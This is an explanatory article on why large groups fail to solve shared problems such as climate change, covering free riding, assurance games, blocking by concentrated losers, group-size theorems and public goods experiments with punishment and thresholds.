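# Why large groups fail to solve shared problems that are cheap to solve, from climate change to AI risk

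## Free riding, failed coordination and blocking by those who would lose

A collective action problem arises when the members of a group, each acting in its own interest, leave the group worse off than if they had acted together. The members can be neighbours, firms or states. Overfishing is an old example and climate change is a much-studied one. Some writers now describe the competition to build powerful AI as a collective action problem too.

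A group may lose far more to a problem every year than it would have to spend to end it, and the problem may still last for decades. This can happen because particular people, companies and governments make the decisions and pay the bill, and each weighs its own cost against its own gain. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that arguing directly from the group's interest to each member's interest is a fallacy of composition.

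There are three common explanations for why large groups fail to solve shared problems. Members may each leave it to others to contribute. They may be willing to contribute but doubt that enough others will. Or a few who would lose heavily from the solution may block it. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case, and each calls for a different remedy.

### Leaving others to pay

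A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air and national defence are the usual examples. Because nobody can exclude the people who did not pay, each member can free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving the cost to others.

Suppose that 100 parties share such a good, and each unit spent on it costs the payer 1 and yields 0.05 to every party, or 5 in all. If all 100 pay one unit, each receives 5 and nets 4. If one party stops paying, it saves 1 and loses only 0.05, so it ends up with 4.95 while the others net 3.95. Not paying leaves a party 0.95 better off however many others pay. If every party reasons this way, nobody pays and everyone gets nothing. Game theorists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

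The result changes if one party has a large enough stake. Each unit spent produces 5 units of benefit, so a party that receives 30 percent of the benefit gets back 1.5 units for each one it spends. It gains by paying even if the other 99 contribute nothing. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gives the general condition: a member will pay for the whole good if its share of the group's benefit is larger than the cost divided by that benefit. Here, that means a share above 1/5, or 20 percent.

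Olson called a group with at least one such member a privileged group. It will probably get its shared good, but too little of it. If each further unit costs 1 and yields less than the last, the party with the 30 percent share stops when another unit would bring the whole group 3.33, because its own share of that is 1. The group would gain from continuing until another unit brought only 1. The large party also bears the entire cost, which Olson described as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

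At the other end is the latent group, so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. With 100 equal shares, the good would have to be worth more than 100 times its cost before anyone paid for it alone. A ratio of five to one, which would delight any investor, is nowhere near enough. (Between the two Olson put intermediate groups, in which nobody gains enough to pay alone but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking. These may or may not succeed.)

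In Olson's theory, selective incentives lead a latent group to act by rewarding or penalizing each member according to whether they contributed. In the example, any fine above 0.95 for not paying makes paying the better choice. Taxes work this way, and Olson observed that no major state in modern history had been able to support itself through voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to encourage them.

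Olson's example of a reward is the American Farm Bureau, whose members had priority access to the county agent, a publicly funded adviser on farming methods. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933. The Bureau was winning popular farm laws in those years, but an agreement had limited how far the agents could favour its members. Olson inferred that farmers had been joining more for the adviser than for the laws. Farm incomes were poor for much of the period, which would also have cut membership, so the case is consistent with his theory but only weak evidence for it.

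Part of a group can sometimes solve a shared problem without the rest. If 21 of the 100 equal parties pay 1 each, each gets back 1.05, even if the other 79 pay nothing. Each would still gain by dropping out if the others kept paying. But if the 21 agree to stop as soon as anyone leaves, 21 becomes a threshold, the minimum participation needed to reach the shared goal. Each of the 21 is then pivotal, meaning that its own choice decides the outcome, and a party that leaves saves 1 but loses 1.05. David Hume made this point in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, whereas among a thousand people each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to others.

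A government can also prevent free riding. Citizens who vote on a tax choose between everyone paying and no one paying, so no voter can free ride. Countries are not bound by any such vote. The Resources commentary *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, written just after the 2007 Bali climate conference, traces the difficulty of supplying global public goods to this gap, since there were 192 states and no world government to make any of them pay.

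### Paying only if the others do

In an assurance game, each party prefers to do its part if enough others do, and not otherwise. An example with two parties, who each decide whether to spend 1 unit, shows how this differs from free riding. In the free-riding game, every unit spent brings 0.75 to each party. In the assurance game, one unit alone achieves nothing, but two units together bring 1.5 to each party. If both spend, each gains a net 0.5 in either game. The table gives the net result for one party.

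| | The other party pays | The other party does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Free riding: 0.5. Assurance: 0.5 | Free riding: −0.25. Assurance: −1 |
| **Do not pay** | Free riding: 0.75. Assurance: 0 | Free riding: 0. Assurance: 0 |

In the free-riding game, each party does better by not paying, whatever the other does. In the assurance game, each does better by matching the other, so cooperation lasts without any penalty once both pay, but neither wants to start if neither is paying. A party in the assurance game should pay only if it thinks the chance that the other will pay is better than two in three, which is the cost divided by the benefit. Two parties who both want the good and would keep their word can therefore stay stuck because they lack confidence in each other. They need a credible promise or a visible first move. A promise doesn't help in the free-riding game, because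 a party that believes it will still not pay and will collect the 0.75.

A prisoner's dilemma can turn into a coordination problem. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on how policies and social norms affect each other, describes how this might happen with climate change. If each nation came to prefer doing its part once most others had committed, the problem would have several stable outcomes. Trade advantages open only to participants could have a similar effect.

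### Sum, weakest effort, best effort

Which game the parties are in depends partly on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three rules:

- The total supplied is the sum of all efforts. Emission cuts are like this, since a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air counts the same wherever it came from.
- The total is only as good as the weakest effort. A disease is not eradicated while it still circulates in one country.
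- The total equals the single best effort. One successful programme to find and deflect an approaching asteroid would protect everybody.

The hundred-party example follows the sum rule. Under the weakest-effort rule, a party that contributes less than the others lowers the whole result to its own level, so a party that wants the good has little reason to free ride, and the situation is close to an assurance game. The main risk is that a party cannot do its part. Resources gives the example of Somalia, which had the last endemic case of smallpox in 1977. The same campaign might have failed if Somalia had lacked a working state, as it did after its government fell in 1991.

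Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder under the weakest-effort rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-effort rule, where one party's success makes everyone else's spending pointless. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people contribute in sequence. Free riding was least common for weakest-effort goods and most common for best-effort ones.

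Resources treats asteroid defence as the easy case because a single country would gladly pay for all of it. Any large country has enough to lose from extinction to make the world a privileged group, meaning one in which at least one member gains enough to provide the shared good alone. But when no party's own gain covers the cost, the best-effort rule gives each of them every reason to wait for somebody else.

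### A small total cost and a few large losers

In the examples so far, every party gains from the solution, but often some would lose. Imagine a country of 10 million households and a clean-air law worth $1 billion a year to them, or $100 each. The law costs $200 million a year, so the ratio of benefit to cost is again five to one. Split equally, the cost would be $20 per household. Instead, it all falls on four firms that each earn $40 million a year, and the law would ruin them because each would have to pay $50 million a year.

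These four firms are a concentrated interest, meaning a small set of parties that each have a large stake in one outcome. Stopping the law is a public good for them, and they are a privileged group, because any one firm would pay for a $10 million lobbying campaign alone if it would kill the bill and save the firm $50 million. The households have five times as much at stake in total, but they are a latent group, because a $20 donation from one household to the campaign for the law barely changes the law's chances of passing. So free riding among those who would gain is also part of this explanation.

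Olson used this reasoning to explain why particular industries so often won tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers. Industries have few firms, and their associations are small. Of 421 trade associations in American metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The advantage is limited to narrow interests on narrow questions, where nobody else has organised. Business as a whole is itself a latent group, and by Olson's account it had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare laws.

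*The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, applies the idea to climate policy. The costs of action fall mostly on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. The American climate bill of 2009 and 2010 offers some evidence of how much such lobbying affects whether a bill passes.

The households could in principle compensate the firms with a side payment, a transfer from those who gain by an agreement to those who lose by it. Here $200 million would cover the firms' whole loss and leave the households $800 million better off. But someone would have to collect $20 from each household, and if contributions were voluntary, households would again free ride.

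### What a "modest" cost is modest against

The clean-air law would cost a fifth as much as the damage it prevents and, if the average household earns $50,000, 0.04 percent of the country's income. Both amounts are small, but the cost would be crushing for the firms, whose agreement is needed if they have the power to stop the law.

People who call a problem cheap to solve usually mean one of the first two comparisons, which show that the solution is worth having and that the group can afford it. Whether anyone will act depends on how the cost to each party whose consent or money is needed compares with that party's own gain. In the hundred-party example, paying would ruin no one, but each party would pay twenty times what its own payment brings back to it.

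### Telling the explanations apart

If free riding is the main obstacle, each party will contribute roughly as much as its own benefit justifies. Those who stand to gain most will carry most of the burden, promises without penalties will fail, and penalties on those who don't contribute will help. In an assurance game, members should do very little below the threshold, nearly all should join above it, and they should then keep the agreement without much policing. If concentrated interests are the obstacle, action should stall where the likely losers are strong and organised, and move forward when somebody compensates them or their business changes. The most telling case is a country that rejects a measure from which it would gain even if no other country acted, because free riding between countries cannot explain that choice.

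Researchers have tried to test whether free riding explains climate policy, but they disagree about what counts as a test. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with elites and judged the evidence for free riding weak. They think conflict between winners and losers describes climate politics better. They assumed that if free riding were the main problem, countries would match one another's policies and do little without a treaty. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that the standard models imply neither, so the tests could not distinguish between the theories. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) held to their view in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

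The hundred-party example supports the objection. Each party there does better by 0.95 if it doesn't pay, however many others pay, so a country in that position would neither copy its neighbours nor offset what they do. One country should do less because others do more only if extra effort brings diminishing returns. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) looked for that offsetting in the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024, but found that countries passed more laws after years in which others had passed more. They also passed more after Joe Biden's election in 2020, when offsetting would have meant fewer. The election estimate uses about four years of data on either side, so other causes are possible, although the result held when Melnick controlled for time trends. Melnick suggests that governments learn from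 one another whether green policy is worthwhile. Such learning is different from assurance and can occur alongside free riding.

Climate pledges also fit the pattern of an assurance game. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own climate targets, and Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, found that they later offered stronger ones when their closest political partners had started with strong ones. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, likewise found that American climate policy can lead other countries to make pledges. But a pledge with no penalty for breaking it is easy to make, even for a government that intends to free ride.

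## Why a worthwhile project can fail as the group grows

As a group grows, some goods become easier to provide and others become almost impossible. Much depends on how fast the required effort rises with the number of members. Olson's prediction, in his account of free riding, that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" is therefore false as a general rule. He reasoned that as more members join, each one's share of the benefit shrinks, and so does the reason to contribute.

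### Does the cost rise with the number of members?

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that Olson was clearly right only about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them. Their example is a university department where computer terminals cost $500 each and anyone may use any of them. In a department of 10, a professor who buys one gets a tenth of its use, so the purchase makes sense only if she values full access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, she would have to value it at more than $50,000.

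But many shared goods cost about the same no matter how many people benefit. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, costs about as much when it benefits a thousand companies as when it benefits one. New members don't raise the cost for someone already willing to pay it, and any of them might be willing too. A larger group is therefore more likely to be what Olson called "privileged", meaning that at least one member would provide the good alone. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer centres deciding whether to join BITNET, an early academic network. In their example, one user had to pay the whole fee, and 1 user in 100 was willing and able to. A centre with 10 users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. With 100 users the chance is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is close to 100 percent.

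Size can also help when people pool their money. Suppose a program costs $125 and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the amounts vary a little, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can cover the cost, and in a group of 10,000, the 16 most generous are enough.

Oliver and Marwell also cite studies of the 1960s in which the size of a city's black population was the best predictor of riots, and the size of a student body the best predictor of campus protests. But a protest needs only a minimum number of people, so group size should help most in cases like these. Oliver and Marwell accept that adding members makes no difference if a good costs so much that nobody is willing or able to pay for it.

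The economists Esteban and Ray raised another objection in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). In their model, groups compete for a prize, such as a favourable government decision, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Members free ride on one another. Smaller groups do better, as Olson expected, if the winners have to divide the prize among themselves and a second hour of work is no harder for a volunteer than the first. But time and money usually become harder to spare the more a person has already given.

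Suppose that when a member doubles their effort, the burden on them quadruples. If a group that has to divide its prize doubles in size, each member stands to win half as much and puts in half the effort, so the group's total effort is unchanged. If the burden rises more steeply than this, or if part of the prize is a public good for the group, the larger group puts in more effort and is more likely to win. Each member still puts in less than before, and when the members divide the whole prize, each ends up worse off in the larger group. Esteban and Ray therefore overturned the claim that large groups lose contests, but members still free ride in their model.

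### Nobody has to reveal what the project is worth to them

People usually know their own stake in a project better than anyone else does. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each member privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and one member's value gives no clue to another's. They proved that as the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile project falls to zero. They also gave an example where this happens even though everyone knows the project is worth its cost. This contradicts the "Coase theorem", the idea that parties free to bargain and pay one another will always reach the efficient outcome.

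Suppose a project costs 2 per member and is worth either 1 or 5 to each member, with equal probability. The average value is 3, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worth its cost. Members who value it at 1 will agree to pay at most 1, so those who value it at 5 must make up the difference. But nobody else can tell who values it at 5, and each of those members would like to claim a value of 1 and pay accordingly. Only the risk of being pivotal, meaning that their own claim stops the project, might deter them.

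Let *p* be the chance that the project goes ahead if a given member reports a value of 1, and *p* + *g* the chance if the same member reports 5. On average, a member who values the project at 1 will pay at most *p*. A member who values it at 5 will pay at most *p* + 5*g*, because above that it would do better to report 1. The average payment is at most *p* + 2.5*g*, and the average cost per head is 2*p* + *g*, so the payments can cover the cost only if *g* is at least two thirds of *p*. In a large group, one report rarely changes the decision, so *g* shrinks towards zero, and *p* must shrink too if the payments are to cover the cost.

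As the group grows from 10 to 100 members, the chance that the project is worth its cost rises from about 95 percent to almost 100 percent. But a scheme that needs everyone's consent and funds itself can carry out the project at most 49 percent of the time with 10 members, and at most about 1.5 percent of the time with 100.

*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) lists the conditions behind this result, which Rob had also reached in 1989. Members' values are private and independent, payment is voluntary, the budget balances, and nobody can keep a member from enjoying the good. Dropping one of these conditions can save the project. In the example, an outside donor could supply the missing 1 per member. A binding majority vote could also pass the project, but if everyone then paid the same, each member who values it at 1 would lose 1.

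### How many people have to act

Many shared projects need people to act as well as pay. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyses a group of *n* members that succeeds if at least *m* of them act. Success is worth *v* to every member, including those who did nothing. The cost of acting varies between members, and each member knows only their own. The highest possible cost is 1 and *v* is less than 1, so some members might refuse to act even if they knew that success depended on them.

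If a project needs *m* of a group's *n* members to act, and success is worth *v* to each member, then without any organisation a member acts only if its cost is below *v* times the chance that exactly *m* − 1 others act. Only in that case does its action decide the outcome. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that if *m* grows more slowly than *n* to the power 2/3, the probability of success can approach 1 as the group grows. If *m* grows faster than that, nobody acts once the group exceeds a certain size.

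The exponent comes from comparing the share of members that the group needs with the share that is willing:

- The group needs a share *m*/*n* to act.
- The chance of being pivotal is at best around 1/√*m*, because the number of people who act varies by chance, typically by about √*m*. If costs range evenly from 0 to 1, the share willing to act is also at most around 1/√*m*.
- For enough members to be willing, *m*/*n* must therefore be smaller than about 1/√*m*, which means that *m* must be smaller than about *n* to the power 2/3.

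For a group of 1,000, *n* to the power 2/3 is 100, or 10 percent of the members. For a group of a million, it is 10,000, or 1 percent. The required share has to keep falling as the group grows, so a group that always needs the same share of its members will fail once it is large enough, even if that share is tiny. By contrast, a group that needs only one volunteer whatever its size, as in the BITNET example, is nearly certain to succeed when it is large.

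The theorem describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it doesn't imply that a group of 200 states will fail if it needs 40 of them to act, even though 40 is more than 200 to the power 2/3, which is about 34. Success is never guaranteed when *m* is more than 1, because nobody has a reason to act if they expect nobody else to.

An organisation can help even if it can't pay or punish anyone. In what Battaglini and Palfrey call a volunteer-based organisation, members first say whether they are willing to act. If at least *m* sign up, the organiser picks *m* of them at random to act. If too few sign up, nobody acts. No one's effort goes to waste, and everyone the organiser picks knows the project will fail without them.

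The sign-up scheme slows the decline considerably. In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, which needs about 500 people out of 10,000, the scheme still succeeds more than 20 percent of the time. Without it, the group would already fail completely at 200 members. But if *m* grows faster than *n* to the power 2/3, the chance of success still falls to zero, and Battaglini and Palfrey proved that the same is true of every scheme that relies only on communication and voluntary action.

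### Three volunteers out of ten

Battaglini and Palfrey illustrate the role of compulsion with a community event that needs three out of ten people to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. Suppose each person values their afternoon at somewhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The event is then worth 5 in total, and the three afternoons are worth at most 3. The figures below are calculated from their model.

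If there is no organisation, everyone whose cost is below some cutoff *c* will act. A person exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so *c* has to equal 0.5 times the chance that exactly two of the nine others act:

*c* = 0.5 × 36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷

The only solution between 0 and 1 is a cutoff of zero. A cutoff of 0.125 comes closest to working. At that cutoff, the chance that exactly two others act is 22 percent, so acting is worth 0.11 to a person for whom it costs 0.125. People near the cutoff would therefore drop out, which would give the rest less reason to act, until nobody did. People would act only if the event were worth at least 0.57 to each of them.

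With a sign-up sheet, the cutoff rises to about 0.257. A person with that cost makes the difference by signing up when exactly two others have signed, which happens 30 percent of the time and is worth 0.149 on average. If they sign up, the organiser will call on them 58 percent of the time, at an average cost of 0.257 × 0.58, also 0.149. At this cutoff, at least three people sign up 49.5 percent of the time.

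A draft that picks three people at random and makes them serve always succeeds. Each of the ten has a 30 percent chance of being picked, so even a person with a cost of 1 expects to lose 0.3 and gain 0.5, and everyone would accept the draft in advance. Once the organiser has drawn the names, though, anyone with a cost above 0.5 would rather not serve. The chance that all three have a cost below 0.5 is only one in eight, so the draft has to remain binding after the draw.

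The same calculation for 100 people, of whom 30 must act, shows how differently the three arrangements respond to size.

| | 10 people, 3 must act | 100 people, 30 must act |
|---|---|---|
| **No organisation** | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| **Sign-up sheet** | Succeeds 49.5% of the time; average gain 0.23 per person | Succeeds 2.4% of the time; average gain 0.01 per person |
| **Draft** | Always succeeds; average gain 0.35 per person | Always succeeds; average gain 0.35 per person |

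The average gains also affect whether anyone will set up a sign-up scheme. If running one costs 0.05 per person, it is worth having for the group of 10 but not for the group of 100. Battaglini and Palfrey show more generally that if an organisation has a fixed cost per member, groups above a certain size will not form one. They therefore expect small groups to be organised and effective, and large groups to be unorganised and ineffective.

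Compulsion is unnecessary if the work can be divided finely enough. Suppose three people can share each afternoon. The organiser can then draw nine of the ten and ask each for a third of an afternoon, so none of them gives up more than 0.33. Because the event needs all nine and is worth 0.5 to each, they will all come. If the event were worth more than 1 to everybody, any three people the organiser picked would also go willingly. The group would then have only the coordination problem of getting someone to do the picking, though a large group with no organiser could still fail to solve it.

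### Waiting to see who goes first

In these models everyone decides simultaneously, but real groups often have time to wait. Countries took 810 days on average to ratify the 1992 climate convention. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, let members act in any period, watch what the others have done, and decide again. Members cannot take back a contribution, and success is worth less the later it comes.

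Time helps because a person with a very low cost can go first and bring the group closer to its threshold. This gives even the unorganised group of ten some chance of success. If the group needs only one volunteer, and at least one member has a cost below *v*, somebody will eventually volunteer, and the only loss is the delay.

If the project needs more than one member to act, the group can stop for good before reaching its threshold, even when enough members have costs below *v*. When a period passes without anyone acting, members have more reason to suspect that the others' costs are high, though they can't rule out that the others are just waiting. The remaining members also become more pessimistic about each other as those with low costs act and leave the pool. Battaglini and Palfrey describe the group as stopping "cold turkey" when none of the remaining members thinks it worthwhile to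 act next.

In very large groups this gradual process disappears, and the project succeeds almost immediately or not at all. The dividing line is again *n* to the power 2/3, and extra time does little for a group on the wrong side of it. Needing even a very small fixed share of the population is enough to make the project fail, a result called the "Curse of Large Numbers".

### When values move together

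Mailath and Postlewaite assumed that knowing how much one person values a project doesn't help predict how much another does, but people often form their opinions from the same evidence. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of a plant that emits chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientific findings about the damage will make many residents more worried at the same time.

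In Pesendorfer's model, a mediator decides whether the plant may run and how much to compensate each resident, and every resident has a veto. A resident would normally gain by exaggerating the harm. But if residents' opinions are correlated, the mediator can judge how plausible each report is by comparing it with the others, which weakens each resident's bargaining position. With many residents, the plant can then run exactly when its benefits exceed the harm, the opposite of what happens with independent values.

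The simplest scheme that achieves this is strange, though. Residents who report serious harm receive money only if every other resident does too. This hardly ever happens in a large group, so the payment has to be enormous when it does. People who dislike risk would want something more dependable. The mediator must also be able to run a deficit in some cases and a surplus in others. Pesendorfer finds that if the budget must balance every time, a large group still has some chance of going ahead with the project.

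Such schemes also require the mediator to know a lot. Neeman (2004) showed that using correlation to extract everyone's full value depends on the unstated assumption that a person's beliefs about the others reveal that person's own value. If two people can hold the same beliefs about the group and still value the project differently, the method fails.

Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, considered a public good whose value to everybody depends partly on a common shock. Hellwig found a scheme that provides the good exactly when it is worthwhile and always balances its budget, but some people would refuse to take part once they knew their own values. Schemes that exploit the correlation between people's values can often persuade them to take part while balancing the budget on average, but these schemes tend to fail if the designer is wrong about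 what people believe. The problem becomes much easier if everyone has to take part and pay an equal share. In a very large group, nobody then has a reason to lie, because a false report changes neither the decision nor the person's bill.

Correlated values make the theorem less general than it first appears, but the voluntary schemes that get around it would be hard to run.

### Shutting out those who don't pay

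Excluding people who don't pay is a more practical solution where it is possible. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, studied goods such as cable television, which any number of people can use at once but which a supplier can withhold. He found that a fixed fee is close to the best possible arrangement in a large group. The supplier provides the good if the fees cover its cost and admits only those who pay.

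This would work for the project that costs 2 per member and is worth 1 or 5 to each. With 10,000 members and a fee of 4.50, about half will pay, raising around 22,500, which covers the cost of 20,000. Someone who values the project at 5 no longer gains by claiming to value it at 1, because they would be excluded. Excluding the other half wastes a benefit of 1 each, since including them would cost nothing, but the result is still much better than no project.

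Norman assumed that the total cost rises in proportion to the number of members. If it stays fixed instead, the payment needed from each person shrinks toward zero as the group grows, and exclusion may be unnecessary. This agrees with Oliver and Marwell's account of goods with a fixed cost.

Nobody can exclude a household from cleaner air or a country from a more stable climate. A group can still try to encourage contributions to goods like these with selective incentives (rewards or penalties that depend on whether someone contributes), as the American Farm Bureau did.

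### Members who care about more than their own gain

All these models assume that people contribute only when it serves their own interest, but caring about others helps less than one might expect. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, analysed a standard model of charity in which people give because they want the good to exist. In this model, the fraction who give falls to zero as the population grows. Andreoni concluded that the model doesn't describe real charity and that people must have other motives for giving.

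Having some members who enjoy contributing for its own sake makes more difference. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that if a fixed share of members do, a large group will succeed whenever the share it needs keeps falling towards zero, even if *m* grows faster than *n* to the power 2/3. But if a group always needs 30 percent of its members and only 10 percent enjoy contributing, their result for voluntary schemes hardly changes. Only evidence about real people can show how many of them will contribute when their own contribution almost certainly makes no difference.

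## Experiments and surveys on paying a small share

Economists usually study free riding with a game that is a small version of the hundred-party example. In each round, every player gets some money and decides how much to put into a shared fund. For each unit contributed, the fund pays every player a fixed return of less than one unit, so players who care only about money should give nothing.

Real players give more than that at first. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which players first gave an average of 40 to 60 percent of their money. In the last round, 73 percent gave nothing.

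### Do larger groups give less?

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 and found that the larger group did worse only when each member's return from the fund was lower. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested groups of up to 100. When each cent given paid 0.30 cents to every player, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. When it paid 0.75 cents, group size made no visible difference.

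Most of these players earned course credit instead of cash. The returns were also very high for groups of that size. At 0.30 cents per player, a cent given in a group of 100 produces 30 cents of total benefit and returns almost a third of the cost to the giver, whereas members of Olson's latent groups get back almost nothing.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) came closer to Olson's case in *Public good provision by large groups* by linking four German laboratories over the internet. Students in eight groups of each kind played ten rounds for cash, with €1.20 each per round.

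| Group size | Return to each player per €1 given | Return to the whole group | Share given in round 1 | Share given in round 10 | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €0.25 | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | €0.02 | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | €0.04 | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | €0.02 | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | €0.04 | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

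Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong about large groups, because the groups of 100 with the higher return gave about as much as the groups of 8. But each euro given in those large groups produced twice as much benefit. When a euro produced €2 in both, the groups of 100 gave half as much. That comparison is a fairer test of Olson's argument, in which a given benefit is spread over more people. It supports a weaker version of his claim, that large groups give less but still give something, even when a player gets back only 2 cents per euro.

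Weimann and colleagues think people give more when it is obvious that everyone would gain from cooperating. They measure how obvious this is by how far each player's return exceeds the break-even level, which is one divided by the number of players. They formed the idea after seeing these results, then tested it successfully in eight further combinations of group size and return.

### Why giving declines, and what punishment does

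In all these groups, giving fell steeply over ten rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who want to match what others give, but at a slightly lower level. If everyone starts at 40 percent and then gives nine tenths of what the others gave in the previous round, giving drops to about 15 percent by round ten, even though nobody is a complete free rider.

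Players in the standard game can respond to a free rider only by giving less themselves, which also hurts the people who are still giving. Fehr and Gächter also let players pay to reduce each other's earnings. Students in groups of four each got 20 tokens a round, and each token put in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In half the rounds, players could then see what each person had given and choose whom to punish. Taking away 10 percent of a person's earnings cost the punisher one token, and larger penalties cost more.

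Punishing is itself a public good, since the punisher pays and the whole group benefits if the free rider starts giving more. Players punished even though a selfish player would leave it to others, and they imposed heavier penalties the further someone's giving fell below the average. In groups that stayed together, average giving rose from 7.5 tokens without punishment to 17.0 with it. In the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. When players met new partners every round, punishment had a smaller effect, raising average giving from 3.7 tokens to 11.5.

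Later work has mostly confirmed that punishment increases giving. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2023) repeated a related experiment in several European laboratories. The results in every laboratory favoured groups that could punish, though in two of them less strongly than in the original experiment. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment works better where people trust one another more. Some free riders also punish people who cooperate, but Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, found that they punish other free riders more.

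Punishment can increase giving without leaving a group better off, because the group loses both the fines and the money spent imposing them. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 people, in groups of 2 to 20. In the first set of games, punishment raised giving from 73 to 80 percent of players' money. But net earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. In a second set of games, net earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance.

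Results varied widely around the averages. In the second set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. In the version published in *Science*, Alsobay and colleagues (2026) found that whether players could talk to each other mattered about three times as much as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. Fehr and Gächter's players couldn't talk, so their result is a poor guide to what penalties would achieve among parties who negotiate first.

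### Groups that must reach a target

The standard game has no threshold, so each contribution does a little good however many others there are. In 2008, Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which a group had to reach a target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later reused the design, describes the rules. Six players got €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and they needed €120 in total, or €20 each. If they succeeded, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept whatever they hadn't given. If they failed, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing what remained of their €40.

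Half of the ten groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 percent risk and none at 10 percent.

The failures at the lower risks are easy to defend. A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10 percent risk and €20 at a 50 percent risk, so meeting the target left players worse off on average in the first case and no better off in the second. At a 90 percent risk, players who all refused to pay would keep only €4 on average, a fifth of what they would keep by succeeding, yet half of those groups still failed.

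The €20 was half of each player's money, which is not a small share. The players also could not talk to each other. A player who expected the others to cover a shortfall could gain by holding back, but if several players did this, the group could run out of rounds before covering it. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which messages between players improved the results, although committed free riders ignored the messages.

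### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and made success cheaper. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, plus €20 set aside to cover losses. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

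Without the threshold, this would be ordinary free riding, because a cheap chip costs the buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to them, although it brings the group €0.50. A known threshold makes it an assurance game, in which each player does best to buy if the others do, and not otherwise. A fair share of 15 chips costs €6. If the other nine players buy 135 chips between them, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses €15.75, because the group misses the threshold. If nobody else buys any, one player can't reach the threshold even by buying the maximum of 20 chips.

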